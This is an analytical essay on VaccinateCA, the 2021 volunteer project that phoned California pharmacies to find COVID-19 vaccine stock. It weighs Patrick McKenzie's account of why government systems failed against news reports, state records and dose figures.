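# VaccinateCA: what a volunteer vaccine-finding project shows about institutions in an emergency

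## How VaccinateCA found and published vaccine locations

VaccinateCA was a volunteer project that ran from January to August 2021 and published where people in California could get a COVID-19 vaccine. Volunteers, and later paid callers, phoned pharmacies and hospitals, asked whether they had vaccine and who could get it, and published the answers on a website. The group soon incorporated as a nonprofit, Call the Shots, Inc. It supplied its data to Google and in the spring expanded its listings to the whole United States. Patrick McKenzie, an American technologist living in Japan and working for the payments company Stripe, prompted the project with a post on Twitter and became its chief executive.

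The fullest account is McKenzie's long essay in Works in Progress, *The story of VaccinateCA* (2022), which argues that the episode exposed a large gap in state capacity, meaning a government's ability to carry out its decisions. He is the only source for many of the inside details. Others can be checked against news reports, which began within days of the project's launch, and against dated engineering notes kept by Simon Willison, a programmer who joined in February 2021. Willison later published the notes as *VaccinateCA internal blog* (2021).

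### Where the doses went

American regulators authorised the first two vaccines in December 2020. The federal government allocated doses to the states, the states passed them to counties, and the counties passed them to health care providers and community groups. The Veterans Administration had its own supply, and in February 2021 the federal government also began sending doses directly to pharmacy chains through the Federal Retail Pharmacy Program. Officials managing one supply had little information about the others. They could also lose track of their own vials, because a hospital system might take delivery at one address and then move the doses to clinics elsewhere. McKenzie recalls telling officials about vaccine in places where their records showed none.

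He estimates that the pharmacy program gave roughly half of all doses, varying from week to week. State figures suggest a smaller share in California, at least early on. The California Department of Public Health (2021) counted 286,610 doses for the program in the week of 7 March. A few weeks earlier, the state was receiving roughly 1.5 million doses a week, according to *Vaccination Pilot Mission in Los Angeles and Alameda Counties Reaches Goals*, a report from Cal OES, the governor's emergency services office. Those figures put the pharmacy share between a sixth and a fifth. The program was growing fast (CVS had just added 119 stores), so his estimate may be closer for later months.

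Doses were scarce, so there were also rules about who came first. The federal government left the details to states and counties, which sorted people into priority tiers. In California, tier 1A held health care workers and residents of long-term care homes. Teachers and people aged 65 or older were in 1B, and younger people whose disabilities made an infection especially dangerous were in 1C. Counties moved through the tiers at different speeds. On 13 January 2021 Governor Gavin Newsom announced that everyone aged 65 or older could now get the vaccine, but KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, reported that many counties were still working through 1A. Pharmacies giving out federal doses had to follow the same local tiers, even when county officials did not know those doses existed.

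This left patients to search by telephone. McClurg, in *With Few Details From Health Officials, Volunteers Create COVID-19 Vaccine Database*, described the search of Tim Schwartz, a 67-year-old San Franciscan. His doctor's office was not vaccinating people his age, and his local Walgreens had no vaccine, only a vague promise of some from head office. The state's website explained how to get vaccinated by referring to clinics, pharmacies and doctors' offices in general, with no links and no way to find one nearby, according to a news report excerpted by Giving Compass. Another San Franciscan, aged 66, told a reporter for KFF Health News' *Tech Companies Mobilize to Schedule Vaccine Appointments, But Often Fall Short* that she had spent about four hours a day searching since Newsom's announcement. MIT Technology Review's *People are fed up with broken vaccine appointment tools* (2021) found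 families across the country spending hours on hotlines and combing through event-ticketing sites.

Meanwhile, doses sat unused. McKenzie writes that in mid-January California had reported to the federal government that it had administered 27% of the doses delivered to it, which ranked it 49th among the states. By 26 January, McClurg put the figure at about half. Supply was also short. KPBS's *Vaccine Chaos* reported that Newsom disclosed in the week of his announcement that an extra shipment the state had counted on would not come.

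### The first night

In his tweet, McKenzie asked for someone in California to take on "a civtech project which matters" (civtech, or civic technology, is software for public purposes) and offered to pay for the servers. He posted it from Japan on 14 January, when it was still the evening of the 13th in California. KFF Health News timed the tweet at 8:43 p.m. on 14 January, but that date cannot be right for California, because the project's launch notice already reported more than 100 calls made on Thursday the 14th. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reposted the notice as *California Covid-19 Vaccine Availability* (2021).

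Karl Yang, then working from Indonesia, answered the tweet by opening a server on Discord, a chat service, and inviting friends from the technology industry. Seventy people had joined by 12:24 a.m. About ten worked through the night as coordinators, collecting lists of health care providers and building a spreadsheet and a simple website that used its data. Manish Goregaokar, a Google engineer in Berkeley, told KQED that he began by helping to gather about 500 phone numbers.

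Nobody knew yet whether pharmacists would tell outsiders if they had the vaccine. At 9:30 in the morning, McKenzie called a Walgreens beside San Francisco's main railway station and asked, without saying who he was, whether a 65-year-old could get the vaccine. The pharmacist said no and told him to try again in two weeks. The answer wouldn't have helped a patient, but it was very useful to the project because it showed that a stranger could get stock information just by asking.

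By McKenzie's count, the volunteers made about 125 calls that day and found 24 sites with vaccine, which is consistent with the launch notice. About one call in five succeeded, and everyone could use the results. Until that morning, each family had been making the same unsuccessful calls separately, and each call took up a pharmacist's time.

### What happened on a call

Before callers received a location, other volunteers checked that it was plausible, partly to avoid ringing "a horse hospital or something", as organiser Zoelle Egner told San Francisco Public Press. A web app then gave each caller one place to ring. In the early version, as Willison explained in *The simplest possible call queue* (2021), organisers kept several filtered lists of locations in Airtable, a spreadsheet-like online database. The app picked a location at random from these and locked it for at least twenty minutes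 so that no other volunteer would ring the same pharmacist.

Most pharmacies were ready to take calls from about 9:30 a.m. At some chains, the caller first heard a recording saying that the pharmacist had no further information about the vaccine and referring people to a website, which had nothing useful either. McKenzie's team trained callers to ignore the recording and press 4 for the pharmacist. If someone else picked up, the caller asked for the pharmacist on duty. The method depended on the pharmacist, who managed the pharmacy's stock and could legally give the injection. McKenzie called the pharmacist's answer "ground truth", and when it conflicted with a database, he believed the pharmacist.

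Following a script, callers first asked the pharmacist whether a 65-year-old could get a COVID-19 vaccine there, which checked both stock and eligibility. If the answer was yes, they asked how to get an appointment, and if it was no, they asked when the pharmacist expected doses and whether anyone nearby had some. Callers had instructions to answer honestly if the pharmacist asked who they were. Carroll Lachnit, a volunteer, told San Francisco Public Press that she usually skipped the introductions to save everyone time and explained herself only when a pharmacist took her for a patient. She was also glad the app had a free-text box, because the answers often didn't fit the questions.

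The caller then entered which groups the site would vaccinate, how to book, and any other conditions, such as accepting only existing patients. If a pharmacist's practice differed from county policy, the project generally published what the pharmacist was doing. New entries appeared on the website within minutes, each showing how recent the information was. Goregaokar told KQED that the site listed a pharmacy's phone number only if the pharmacy wanted bookings by phone, to keep the public from jamming the lines.

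Volunteers could make only a few hundred calls a day, so the organisers had to choose each one carefully. They tried not to call places that would never have vaccine or spend a whole morning on one city. A "call captain" watched the results arrive and could have the queue rearranged within minutes. On the fourth day, callers noticed a run of successes at Safeway, a supermarket chain with pharmacies. They guessed that its warehouses had begun supplying all its stores, moved every Safeway to the front of the queue, and a few hours later did the same for other chains with the same owner.

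Volunteers called pharmacies to find out where vaccine was available, and sometimes a call made more of it available. A pharmacist at a Rite Aid in San Bernardino County told a volunteer to book through the county's website. The volunteer had looked at that website often and had never seen a Rite Aid on it. The pharmacist called the county at once. McKenzie writes in Works in Progress that all 13 Rite Aids in the county had vaccine but none had received an appointment. He says the fix took about half an hour and, by the team's estimate, released more than 500 doses. Goregaokar told KQED the same story in early 2021, without those numbers, and added that volunteers then warned other Rite Aids in the area. McKenzie hoped to find more errors on this scale but says he did not.

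### How many callers a fresh list needs

McKenzie argues that officials could have done all this themselves, based on how few callers it would have taken. California has about 6,000 pharmacies, and he estimates that one call-centre agent can speak to about 100 pharmacists a day. Calling every pharmacy daily would therefore take about 60 agents, or about 20 if each pharmacy were called every three days.

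The smaller team means older data. If calls are spread evenly over a cycle of *T* days, entries are between zero and *T* days old, with an average age of *T*/2. The number of agents needed is 6,000 / (100 × *T*), or 60/*T*. The number of agents times the average age is therefore always 30, so halving the average age requires twice as many agents.

| Agents | Days between calls to one pharmacy | Average age of an entry | Oldest entry |
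|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | half a day | 1 day |
| 20 | 3 | a day and a half | 3 days |
| 5 | 12 | 6 days | 12 days |

The first two rows are McKenzie's. The third applies his figures to the five agents the project's first call centre started with. His estimate of 100 calls per agent per day is probably too high, since he puts the average call at five minutes, and 100 such calls would take more than eight hours without a break. At 80 calls a day, the daily census would need 75 agents. This hardly weakens his argument, because 75 agents is still a small contract for a call centre.

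In its first weeks, the project came nowhere near calling every location every day. Egner told KQED, in a report last updated on 5 February, that the team had made over 6,000 calls to more than 3,400 locations, which is fewer than two calls per location in about three weeks. The choice of which location to call next therefore mattered a lot, and a listing was a good lead but no guarantee. A woman in Sacramento called four pharmacies from the site before one could vaccinate her 76-year-old mother, KFF Health News reported. Another user, searching for her 83-year-old father in Oakland, found the process so slow that she gave up and waited for his health plan to get in touch. Some listings were wrong because county rules had changed since the call. Georges Benjamin of the American Public Health Association praised volunteer-run data sites as often faster and more accurate than federal ones,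 but pointed out to McClurg that nobody was checking whether their information stayed accurate.

### Call centres, money and Google

VaccinateCA had 250 volunteers in under a week and about 300 by early February. McKenzie did not expect them to last. Calling dozens of pharmacies to find one with vaccine is dull work, and in the second week the team struggled to make a few hundred calls a day. He phoned technology executives until one lent him a call-centre team in Guadalajara, Mexico, for a few weeks at no charge. The agents started on 25 January, and five of them were enough to bring the total above 500 calls a day.

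When the loan ran out, the project had to pay. McKenzie had first funded it with $20,000 of his savings on a prepaid debit card. He later raised about $1.2 million, mostly from people in the technology industry, and estimates that fundraising and its paperwork took half his working time. He thinks investors would have backed a company more readily, but that health officials and other partners would have distrusted one. About half the money went to a staff of around ten, and about half to commercial call centres. Between 5 and 25 paid callers worked at any one time, alongside a few hundred volunteers who made at least one call in a given month. If each made 100 calls a day, 25 callers could call every pharmacy in California in about two and a half days.

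The website drew tens of thousands of users a day at its peak, but few Californians had heard of it. Far more would type a question into Google. Google had announced that its search engine and maps would show vaccination sites, but the first states covered were Arizona, Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, according to Lovett in *Google adds feature to help users find COVID-19 vaccination sites*. The company lacked data it trusted for California. Goregaokar found the responsible team inside Google, and the volunteers explained to that team how they decided which calls to make, cross-checked answers and handled corrections.

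On 2 March 2021 Google began showing VaccinateCA's data across California. McKenzie quotes a Google statement that the data added about 5,000 sites, when the company otherwise had reliable information on 127. Google wrote the statement to help the project raise money, so it had a reason to be generous, though the figures are specific. The 5,000 probably includes many sites known to have no vaccine that day, since in late February the project knew of 1,025 places in the state that had any. The partnership was easy to verify at the time. In April McKenzie told readers of his site, Kalzumeus (2021), to search Google Maps for a vaccine in California and look at the citations.

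### Beyond California

The founders had expected groups in other states to copy their software and methods. Similar sites did appear in Georgia, Michigan, New Jersey, Texas and elsewhere, but McKenzie concluded that most would stall. A volunteer group could either copy official websites automatically, and be no more accurate than they were, or hire a call centre for a six-figure sum. He decided to cover the country from one organisation instead.

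Willison joined VaccinateCA on 22 February to build a new database, VIAL, because the project was outgrowing Airtable. The project tried VIAL first in Oregon, where calls began in early March. By the middle of the month, Willison noted that callers had been using it for Oregon for over a week. On 1 April California had still not moved to VIAL, and Willison warned in *VIAL* (2021) that Airtable's limits were "fast approaching".

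McKenzie guessed that the country had 50,000 locations worth calling, and calculated that calling them all daily would take 500 agents. The team couldn't simply scale up its calls to that level, so it looked for doses that others had already announced. It negotiated a data exchange with VaccineFinder, the service behind the upcoming federal site Vaccines.gov. The exchange brought in reports from some large pharmacy chains, so callers could cut back to spot checks of those pharmacies.

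To find doses held by counties, the project invented "web banking". The United States has 3,143 counties, and in many rural ones the health department's only public presence was a Facebook page. Volunteers spent hundreds of hours finding these pages and then followed them on their phones. When a county announced a clinic at a church the next Tuesday, a volunteer entered the address, hours and any restrictions into VIAL, with a link to the post as evidence. If the county had left out the address, someone called to ask. Outside programmers contributed scrapers, small programs that copy appointment data from official sites. The programmer who covered Illinois was in middle school. All these sources overlapped, so other volunteers compared pairs of entries to judge whether they were the same place. McKenzie's team looked for software that could do this reliably and found none.

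The national site, Vaccinate The States, went up on 23 April 2021. McKenzie blogged about it that day, and Willison (2021) wrote about it soon after. McKenzie's essay nevertheless describes the launch as quiet, with the public announcement held back until 4 May to avoid upstaging President Biden's presentation of Vaccines.gov. In May the project was tracking more than 75,000 locations. It also offered a free map that any health department could put on its own website, and at least four California counties did so.

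### The early closure

McKenzie had planned to stop at the end of August, when he expected finding a vaccine to be no harder than finding other American health care, but the money ran out first. By his account, donors and nearly everyone they knew had been vaccinated, and the donors thought the supply problem was over. The team disagreed, at least as of June, but could not persuade enough funders, and promised grants went to other causes. It let its paid staff go at the end of that month, ended the call-centre contract and kept the automated parts running with volunteers for a few more weeks.

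VaccinateCA's public explanation, *Vaccinate The States is winding down* (2021), posted on 27 July, did not mention funding. It said that finding accurate information about vaccination sites was "not the critical problem in the United States anymore" and that other organisations were better placed to solve the remaining problems. Updates to the national data stopped that day, while the California list continued until 2 August and data for some county partners until 16 August. Both accounts can be true, since vaccine was easier to find in late July than in June, and a closing message to partners would probably not discuss problems with donors. Funding ran out about two months before McKenzie had planned to stop.

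## McKenzie's explanation of why official systems failed

McKenzie bases his argument on the fact that VaccinateCA's method needed no new technology and very little money. Governments had far more staff, money and authority than the volunteers, yet he knows of none that set up a call centre to ask pharmacists what vaccine they had. In Works in Progress he calls it "a titanic gap in state capacity" that the best-resourced organisations in the world failed to think of, approve and carry out a plan non-specialists had drawn up in a few hours.

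One official told McKenzie that agencies couldn't use volunteers directly, partly because of union labour rules. McKenzie accepts this, but an agency could still have hired a call centre. Cost wasn't the obstacle either. In an October 2025 interview with the Public Service Podcast, which alethios published as *Patrick McKenzie*, he put VaccinateCA's call-centre bill at about $400,000, which is less than his essay implies and tiny compared with California's budget.

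If officials had the means and didn't use them, the cause must be how their institutions worked. McKenzie points to four problems: nobody was responsible for getting a dose from freezer to arm, officials trusted databases over pharmacists, governments bought software badly, and people with power feared blame.

### Nobody looking for idle doses

McKenzie's best example of no one being responsible is the 13 Rite Aids in San Bernardino County that had no bookings. He doesn't know why their data never reached the county's website. The company may have forgotten to send it, a spam filter may have caught it, or an overworked county employee may have missed it.

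McKenzie focuses on why nobody noticed the unused doses, which could stay in the freezer even when everyone did their own job properly. Pharmacists serve the patients who turn up and don't go looking for more. He says the county did not track stock at individual pharmacies. A logistics manager at Rite Aid might have seen that 50 doses of a product had been delivered and 50 remained, but had no reason to treat this as an emergency.

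California's account conflicts with the claim that nobody had the job. According to the California Department of Technology's *My Turn* (2021), an award nomination, Governor Newsom asked the state's chief information officer, Amy Tong, in December 2020 to make sure the whole process worked, from ordering doses to injecting them and reporting the results. The state also had a system called myCAvax for tracking providers' orders and stock. In its January 2021 program requirements, the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) required every provider to report its stock daily. If the 13 Rite Aids were following the rules, their unused doses were already visible in a federal database.

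An official was in charge, and data probably existed, but nobody spent the day looking for pharmacies that had vaccine but no patients and phoning to ask why. McKenzie's argument still holds when narrowed to that claim, though it relies heavily on one case.

### Databases and pharmacists

McKenzie says officials saw the search for vaccine as a software problem. Several supply chains each had their own database, so governments wanted a contractor to connect the databases.

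His main example is an unnamed University of California hospital system. The state's shipping spreadsheet had one row for it, with the address of the central warehouse that supplied all its clinics. In the interview McKenzie says there were 45 clinics, perhaps only as an illustration. State officials thought they could list vaccine only at the warehouse, where no patient could get an injection. VaccinateCA knew which clinics had doses because its callers had phoned them. Bad location data also misdirected new shipments. McKenzie says some sites asked why they were getting more vaccine when they had already received some that week.

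Nobody can check the hospital story without the name, but other people described the same fragmented records. Atul Butte, a health data scientist at the University of California, San Francisco, said in KFF Health News' *California’s Vaccine Appointment Website Has Glitches. No Surprise?* that the state's booking site drew on four databases, covering shipments, stock, immunisation records and appointments. The immunisation registry was old and split across regions. But Butte drew nearly the opposite conclusion from McKenzie. He thought the site was a success given where California had been two months earlier, because lining up the county records took a lot of work the public never saw.

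Patients could learn where to go that day from a call to a pharmacist, but officials also needed databases for other tasks, such as identifying which of a county's residents were still unvaccinated. The health director of rural Nevada County told CalMatters that he valued the state's system for this. McKenzie's criticism is strongest as an argument that officials could have started phoning in January while they kept working on the databases.

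In the project's first days, team members described their idea for a map to an official working on vaccine distribution. The official thought the government could build one fairly quickly, but worried that elderly people and front-line workers would make a trip only to be "turned away because a website was wrong". The official added that people without smartphones, who were more likely to need the early doses, wouldn't benefit at all. McKenzie replied that the first concern was "a persuasive argument against shipping a map which was wrong", and that being unable to help everyone was no reason to help nobody. Five days later the official wrote back, impressed, and offered to help.

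The official's worry was reasonable. KFF Health News reported that a fault in the state's booking site let anyone registered in California book an appointment in rural Kings County, and clinics there had to turn away people who had driven in from neighbouring counties. But this also shows that a government site could make the mistake the official feared. A wrong listing on VaccinateCA probably did less harm on average, since most users would have had to phone or book before setting out.

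### What California bought

McKenzie writes that governments "purchase processes, not outcomes". In the interview with alethios, he repeats his friend Dave Guarino's rule of thumb that software companies expect to do 10% of the work before launch and 90% afterwards, as they learn what users need, while government contracts reverse the proportions. An agency that orders a rationing system for the winter may be stuck with it in the spring. McKenzie says some websites kept enforcing residency restrictions because the contract hadn't included a way to switch them off.

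McKenzie's main example is My Turn, California's official website for checking eligibility and booking appointments, which the state commissioned from the consulting firm Accenture. He complains that it cost more than $50 million in 2021, could not show available appointments until early March, and did not connect with several counties' booking systems. Those counties had hired their own consultants without asking for compatibility with My Turn, and later had budgetary and political reasons not to pay for changes.

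McKenzie is roughly right about the cost. State officials gave the $50 million figure to CalMatters, a nonprofit news organisation, for *State's 'MyTurn' Website Bypassed for Most Vaccine Appointments* (2021). McKenzie describes $18 million of this as an initial cheque to Accenture, but the contract, which CalMatters obtained, set $18 million as the maximum, with $6.9 million for development. The California Department of Technology gives a larger total of $93 million, which also covers myCAvax, software for running clinics, volunteer sign-up, reporting and maintenance. VaccinateCA spent far less, but it never had to run a clinic or record an injection, so the difference in spending is weak evidence about value for money.

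McKenzie's March date is wrong, at least as he puts it. David Cardenas, chief information officer of Los Angeles County's health department, told Techwire that the public My Turn site was running by 19 January and that pilot clinics in Los Angeles and San Diego counties opened on it within days. Ostrov reported in *California Activates Statewide 'MyTurn' Vaccine Clearinghouse Website* that health care workers and people aged 65 or older could use it to book in January. When Techwire published its report in February, clinics had given more than 382,000 vaccinations through My Turn. McKenzie may mean that the site couldn't show appointments across the whole state, which remained true well after March.

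My Turn kept changing, so it also doesn't fit the picture of a contractor delivering a fixed specification. Cardenas said the build took about ten days, and the department describes daily team meetings and weekly changes of priority. By June, according to the California Department of Technology's *My Turn Opens the “Front Door” to Vaccine Access* (2021), the site had added a search for walk-in clinics, a second-dose finder, and help with transport and home vaccination.

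The late start is harder to defend. According to the award nomination, the need for a public booking site became clear in early January, when the state's old flu-vaccine system proved inadequate. But vaccine had been arriving since December, and officials had known for most of 2020 that it was coming. In NBC News' *Remember the Obamacare website?*, Daniel Schuman of the advocacy group Demand Progress made a similar complaint about the federal government. He said the nine months it took to develop a vaccine were long enough to build and test a website.

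McKenzie's complaint that official systems were poorly connected has the best support. Fortune (2021) reported that Orange County paid $1.2 million for its own app. In April CalMatters found that My Turn could book appointments at some mass vaccination sites and county clinics, but not at pharmacies with federal doses or at large providers such as Kaiser Permanente. A search for Dodger Stadium's postal code did not bring up the stadium's mass vaccination site. In much of Santa Clara County, users saw a message that there were no appointments and had to scroll down to find links to places that had them. My Turn bookings accounted for about 27% of the state's daily vaccinations.

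The state denied there was a problem. In StateScoop's *California officials defend $50M vaccine website*, a department spokeswoman said there was "no incompatibility" with other vaccine programs, since all counties had clinics in My Turn and it was referring thousands of people to sites it didn't run. She was counting places people could find through My Turn, rather than places where they could book, as its critics were. The difference mattered to patients, who had to go through the whole process again if they followed a link to another provider.

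Better procurement would have fixed only part of this. The state had handed vaccine distribution to the insurer Blue Shield, which threatened to withhold doses from providers that wouldn't sign up to My Turn. Santa Clara County resisted, negotiated a looser agreement and kept its own booking system. No change to Accenture's contract would have made the county join. McKenzie seems to agree, since he introduces the episode by remarking that all software problems are people problems.

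The state also defends My Turn by its results. In *MyTurn Working for California* (2021), the California Department of Technology calculated that the 100,000 vaccinations a day found through the site would have ranked the site seventh among states. But many of those people would have found an appointment some other way. The award nomination credits My Turn with lifting California from last place to the bottom quarter of states in a single weekend, which a new booking site could hardly have done so quickly. It also mentions a "Data Quality Strike Team" that got providers to report their injections properly, so some of the improvement may have been better reporting. In that case, the figure of 27% of doses used, which had prompted McKenzie's tweet, made the January backlog look worse than it was.

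### The memory of healthcare.gov

The Obama administration's health insurance website, healthcare.gov, failed almost as soon as it launched in 2013, and McKenzie believes this still frightened Democrats in 2021. The Biden administration wanted a national vaccine finder but, he says, would not consider building one itself in a few weeks. It chose VaccineFinder and Castlight Health, outside partners that could take the blame if things went wrong. Castlight, whose database received the pharmacies' stock reports, already had a contract for routine vaccines, which saved paperwork. But its system was old, and McKenzie says Castlight took more than two weeks to add map coordinates to a file for partners, which his own team would have done in minutes.

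The fear of another healthcare.gov was real. The U.S. Digital Service, a federal technology team that helped with Vaccines.gov, recalls in *Critical code* that engineers prepared the site for 100 million simultaneous users. Traffic never came close to that level. According to slides from the National Adult and Influenza Immunization Summit (2023), the site had 121 million visits in total over nearly two years, from May 2021 to March 2023.

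McKenzie thinks officials misunderstood Healthcare.gov's failure. That site had to exchange personal records with many agencies and insurers for each user, whereas a vaccine finder shows everyone the same list, which a very cheap server can do. He says the unnecessary preparation delayed the vaccine site by weeks.

The evidence for a delay is weaker. *Need a COVID-19 vaccine?* (MPR News, 2021) reports that Biden promised Vaccines.gov in March with a deadline of 1 May, and that it launched on 30 April. A rougher version had been public since late February, when it covered more than 20,000 locations (Fortune, 2021). The team also spent time on plain language, accessibility, a Spanish version, text messages and a call centre. Mina Hsiang, who worked on both healthcare.gov and Vaccines.gov, told the U.S. Digital Service that the government had learned from healthcare.gov, because this time technologists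 were involved from the start.

### Doses missing from the map

McKenzie also blames fear for gaps in what Vaccines.gov showed. He writes that some pharmacy chains agreed to join the federal program only if the government kept their stock off the site. Some expected bad publicity when they ran out, some saw the vaccine as a distraction from their main business, and some worried that people would harass their pharmacists. Others may have been missing because they had ticked an opt-out button for flu vaccine years earlier. He hints that confidentiality agreements prevent him from naming the chains.

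The official documents describe a more ordinary obstacle, which was that providers had to choose to be listed. In November 2020 the CDC (2020) told providers that VaccineFinder would help the public once vaccines were "widely available". Its later page *COVID-19 Vaccine Provider Information* required daily stock reports but made public display optional. A State of Connecticut guide for providers explained that every location was hidden by default, so a pharmacy didn't need to negotiate or opt out to stay off the map. The Philadelphia Department of Public Health said in *Make Your Provider Page Public with VaccineFinder!* that it and the CDC were asking providers to switch their pages on. Even in March 2023, only 35,056 of the 93,427 locations reporting stock were visible to the public.

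McKenzie's claim of secret deals with large chains is harder to reconcile with other accounts. John Brownstein, VaccineFinder's founder, told NBC News in March 2021 that the site had data for every Walgreens, CVS, Kroger, Walmart and Costco. The Verge's *Biden’s COVID-19 vaccine website builds on a swine flu tool* reported that the site showed every pharmacy giving vaccinations under the federal program. McKenzie may know of smaller chains or later exceptions, but no other source used here confirms them. His criticism applies better to the CDC's plan, which reserved the public finder for when vaccine was plentiful, even though people needed the most help finding it when it was scarce.

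McKenzie is more tentative about doses held by states. He suggests that Vaccines.gov would show none of them, at least at its launch, because governors did not want to give Biden credit for their work and the White House did not want a site that served some states much better than others. He says this "theory is a theory", and that it came from someone with more experience of Washington than he has. Brownstein's account contradicts it. He told NPR, in the story carried by MPR News, that five states had shown all their providers in February and that the "vast majority of states" did so at launch. Brownstein had an interest in making the site look complete, but his claim is specific and McKenzie's is second-hand. Brownstein did tell The Verge that each state decided when to go public, so politics may have delayed some of them.

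McKenzie says fear also held back the technology companies. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, which many politicians blamed partly on social media, he says the companies' public relations teams told staff to avoid press coverage, which hindered their own public health teams. In the interview he adds that one major software company had written a plan much like VaccinateCA's, but the plan never got past middle management. He names neither the company nor his sources. By mid-March, however, Apple Maps and Facebook were using VaccineFinder's data, and Facebook had announced its own vaccine information service. McKenzie's explanation may well be right, but only for January and February.

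California's officials were sometimes less defensive than McKenzie suggests. Adam Jenkins, a 24-year-old developer, wrote a program that kept refreshing My Turn to find appointments for his mother, who was booking them for other people. When the state's chief information security officer emailed him, Jenkins expected to be told to stop, but CalMatters reported that the officer praised the program and offered him a key that would identify it to My Turn as friendly.

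### McKenzie's remedies

In the interview with alethios, McKenzie proposed three changes. In an emergency, leaders should announce that officials should put saving lives before paperwork whenever the two conflict. Governments should prepare a binder of exemptions from normal procedure that would take effect when the president made a formal finding. And small teams with unusual freedom should work inside government, perhaps in the U.S. Digital Service, a governor's office or the National Guard. Dave Kasten, a VaccinateCA volunteer, had pointed out to him that a governor can call up thousands of Guard members and could simply have told them to start phoning.

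The small teams are the most promising. A team like this could have made the calls and looked for pharmacies with stock and no bookings. It would need a clear mandate, though. Tong was formally responsible for the whole process, yet a volunteer found the San Bernardino error. New Jersey offers some evidence that the approach works. The state had a list of providers but no current information on appointments, so it built a finder with outside technologists, who describe the work in U.S. Digital Response's *COVID-19 Vaccine Appointment Finders*. But they combined data from the main providers' booking systems, which is closer to the database approach McKenzie criticises than to phoning pharmacists.

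Exemptions prepared in advance would do less than McKenzie hopes. Governments were already skipping normal procedure. California gave Blue Shield its contract without competitive bidding, and the CDC did the same with the consulting firm Deloitte, according to FedScoop's *Unusable and unused vaccine systems hinder Biden’s COVID-19 response*. My Turn went from contract to launch in days. Prepared exemptions might have let work start sooner, but a presidential finding would not have made Santa Clara County give up its own booking system.

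A public statement of priorities is meant to reduce fear and would cost almost nothing, but it might not be believed. In his essay, McKenzie asks why a cautious lawyer would trust informal reassurances from a state that had just threatened doctors' licences. The statement would have to come before any threats, and officials would need to see their superiors stand by someone who had followed it and made a mistake. The interviewer added that public employees gain little when a risk succeeds and can suffer badly when it fails. McKenzie answered that governments could still tinker "around the margins". He suggested letting one department try the exemptions first and using its successes to persuade the others, which he expects to take decades.

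## The dispute over scarcity, equity and lives saved

McKenzie's explanation assumes that California had vaccine it was failing to use. Officials mostly said there was too little to go round. If they were right, a better list of pharmacies would have changed who got vaccinated each day, but not how many people did. The same question matters for the equity rules and for the number of lives VaccinateCA saved, because it affects whether the rules left doses unused for longer and whether the phone calls got doses used sooner.

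### What the 27% figure measured

McKenzie's mid-January figure, 27% of delivered doses administered, is slightly lower than the state's. The California Department of Public Health's *COVID-19 Vaccine Doses Shipped* (2021) lists 971,829 doses administered out of 2,948,350 shipped by 13 January, or 33%. Local News Matters put California at about 30% and Texas at about 55%.

Some of the apparent backlog came from bad record-keeping. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Data problems hurt California’s COVID-19 vaccine distribution efforts* (2021), Yolo County's health officer, Aimee Sisson, told legislators in February that state records showed her county using 51% of its doses when it had used 74%. The records were also missing doses from Los Angeles County. If the state had undercounted every county as badly as Yolo, the true share of doses used statewide by 13 January would have been about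 48%.

The shipments also included second doses, which patients needed three or four weeks after the first. By the state's count, at most 971,829 people had received a first dose, so providers needed to reserve at most that many second doses. That leaves about a million doses, a third of the total, that had been neither given nor needed as second doses. But if Yolo's error was typical and providers kept a second dose for every patient, the two together would account for about 96% of the shipments. That is an extreme assumption, since some patients had already had their second dose, but it means the 27% figure alone proves little.

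Holding doses back was also a choice, and Andrew Noymer, an epidemiologist at UC Irvine, defended it in The Sacramento Bee's *California lags far behind the rest of U.S. in COVID vaccinations* (2021). He warned that if the state pushed out everything it had, second doses would not arrive on time. Britain had chosen to delay second doses so that it could protect more people quickly with a first. The study that encouraged British officials in early February covered the AstraZeneca vaccine, which California wasn't using.

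A hearing paper from the California State Assembly (2021) gives the doses delivered and administered each week. The trend in these figures is more informative than any single one. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Date (2021) | Delivered | Given | Share given | Unused | Weeks to use them at that week's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January | 2.18 million | 0.73 million | 34% | 1.45 million | 4.8 |
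| 16 January | 3.23 million | 1.30 million | 40% | 1.92 million | 3.4 |
| 23 January | 4.14 million | 2.19 million | 53% | 1.94 million | 2.2 |
| 30 January | 4.76 million | 3.27 million | 69% | 1.49 million | 1.4 |
| 6 February | 6.96 million | 4.45 million | 64% | 2.51 million | 2.1 |

The share of doses given doubled in three weeks, but the number of unused doses was about the same on 30 January as on 9 January. The state had increased its injections from 300,000 a week to more than a million, which was about as fast as new doses arrived. According to the Assembly paper, the figures may be inaccurate. Late reports of earlier injections could also make the improvement look sharper than it was.

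Both sides were partly right, at different times. California had nearly five weeks' stock on 9 January, so supply wasn't holding the state back then. By early February it was starting to. Khan (2021) reported in *Coronavirus Today* that Mark Ghaly, the state's health secretary, called supply the "rate-limiting step". Los Angeles was receiving smaller shipments, and some people were losing first-dose appointments because others were due their second.

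Idle stock doesn't prove that patients lacked information. Khan gives other reasons for the slow start, which a list of pharmacies would not have fixed. California at first limited vaccine to 2.4 million health care workers and residents of long-term care homes, while Texas and Florida opened it to older people in December. Many of those eligible first didn't want it, and only 55% of Los Angeles city firefighters had come forward. David Lubarsky, who ran UC Davis Health, compared the policy to holding a plane at the gate until every first-class passenger had boarded. Nationally, the federal government had also set aside far more doses for nursing homes than they needed, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Why is it taking so long to vaccinate Americans?*, and a list of pharmacies would not have released those doses either.

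The best evidence that people lacked information about where to find vaccine comes from VaccinateCA's own calls. McKenzie writes in Works in Progress that patients overwhelmed the best-known pharmacy chains while mid-sized chains often had doses and few callers. Many people gave up after one pharmacy turned them away, not knowing that another across the street might have vaccine. McKenzie told his father in Illinois, who had searched for hours, to try the third-largest chain in Chicago, and his father had two appointments within minutes. This mismatch probably mattered most in the second half of January, when VaccinateCA happened to launch, because Californians aged 65 or older had just become eligible and the state still had several weeks' stock.

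### When a better list helps

McKenzie explains the value of information by describing a grocery store where customers can't see the queues. The same reasoning applies to two vaccination sites that each serve 10 people an hour, with 30 people waiting at one and 10 at the other. If nobody can see the queues, the quiet site runs out of patients after an hour and the busy site takes three hours to serve everyone. If people can see both queues and switch, 20 wait at each site and everyone is served within two hours.

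McKenzie overstates the harm when he says that hidden queues hurt every patient. If the last ten people at the busy site move to the back of the other queue, each of them saves an hour and nobody else's wait changes. But he is right that people who can't switch may benefit when others do. Suppose the ten who move were instead 11th to 20th in the busy queue. They finish no earlier than before, but the ten people behind them finish an hour sooner.

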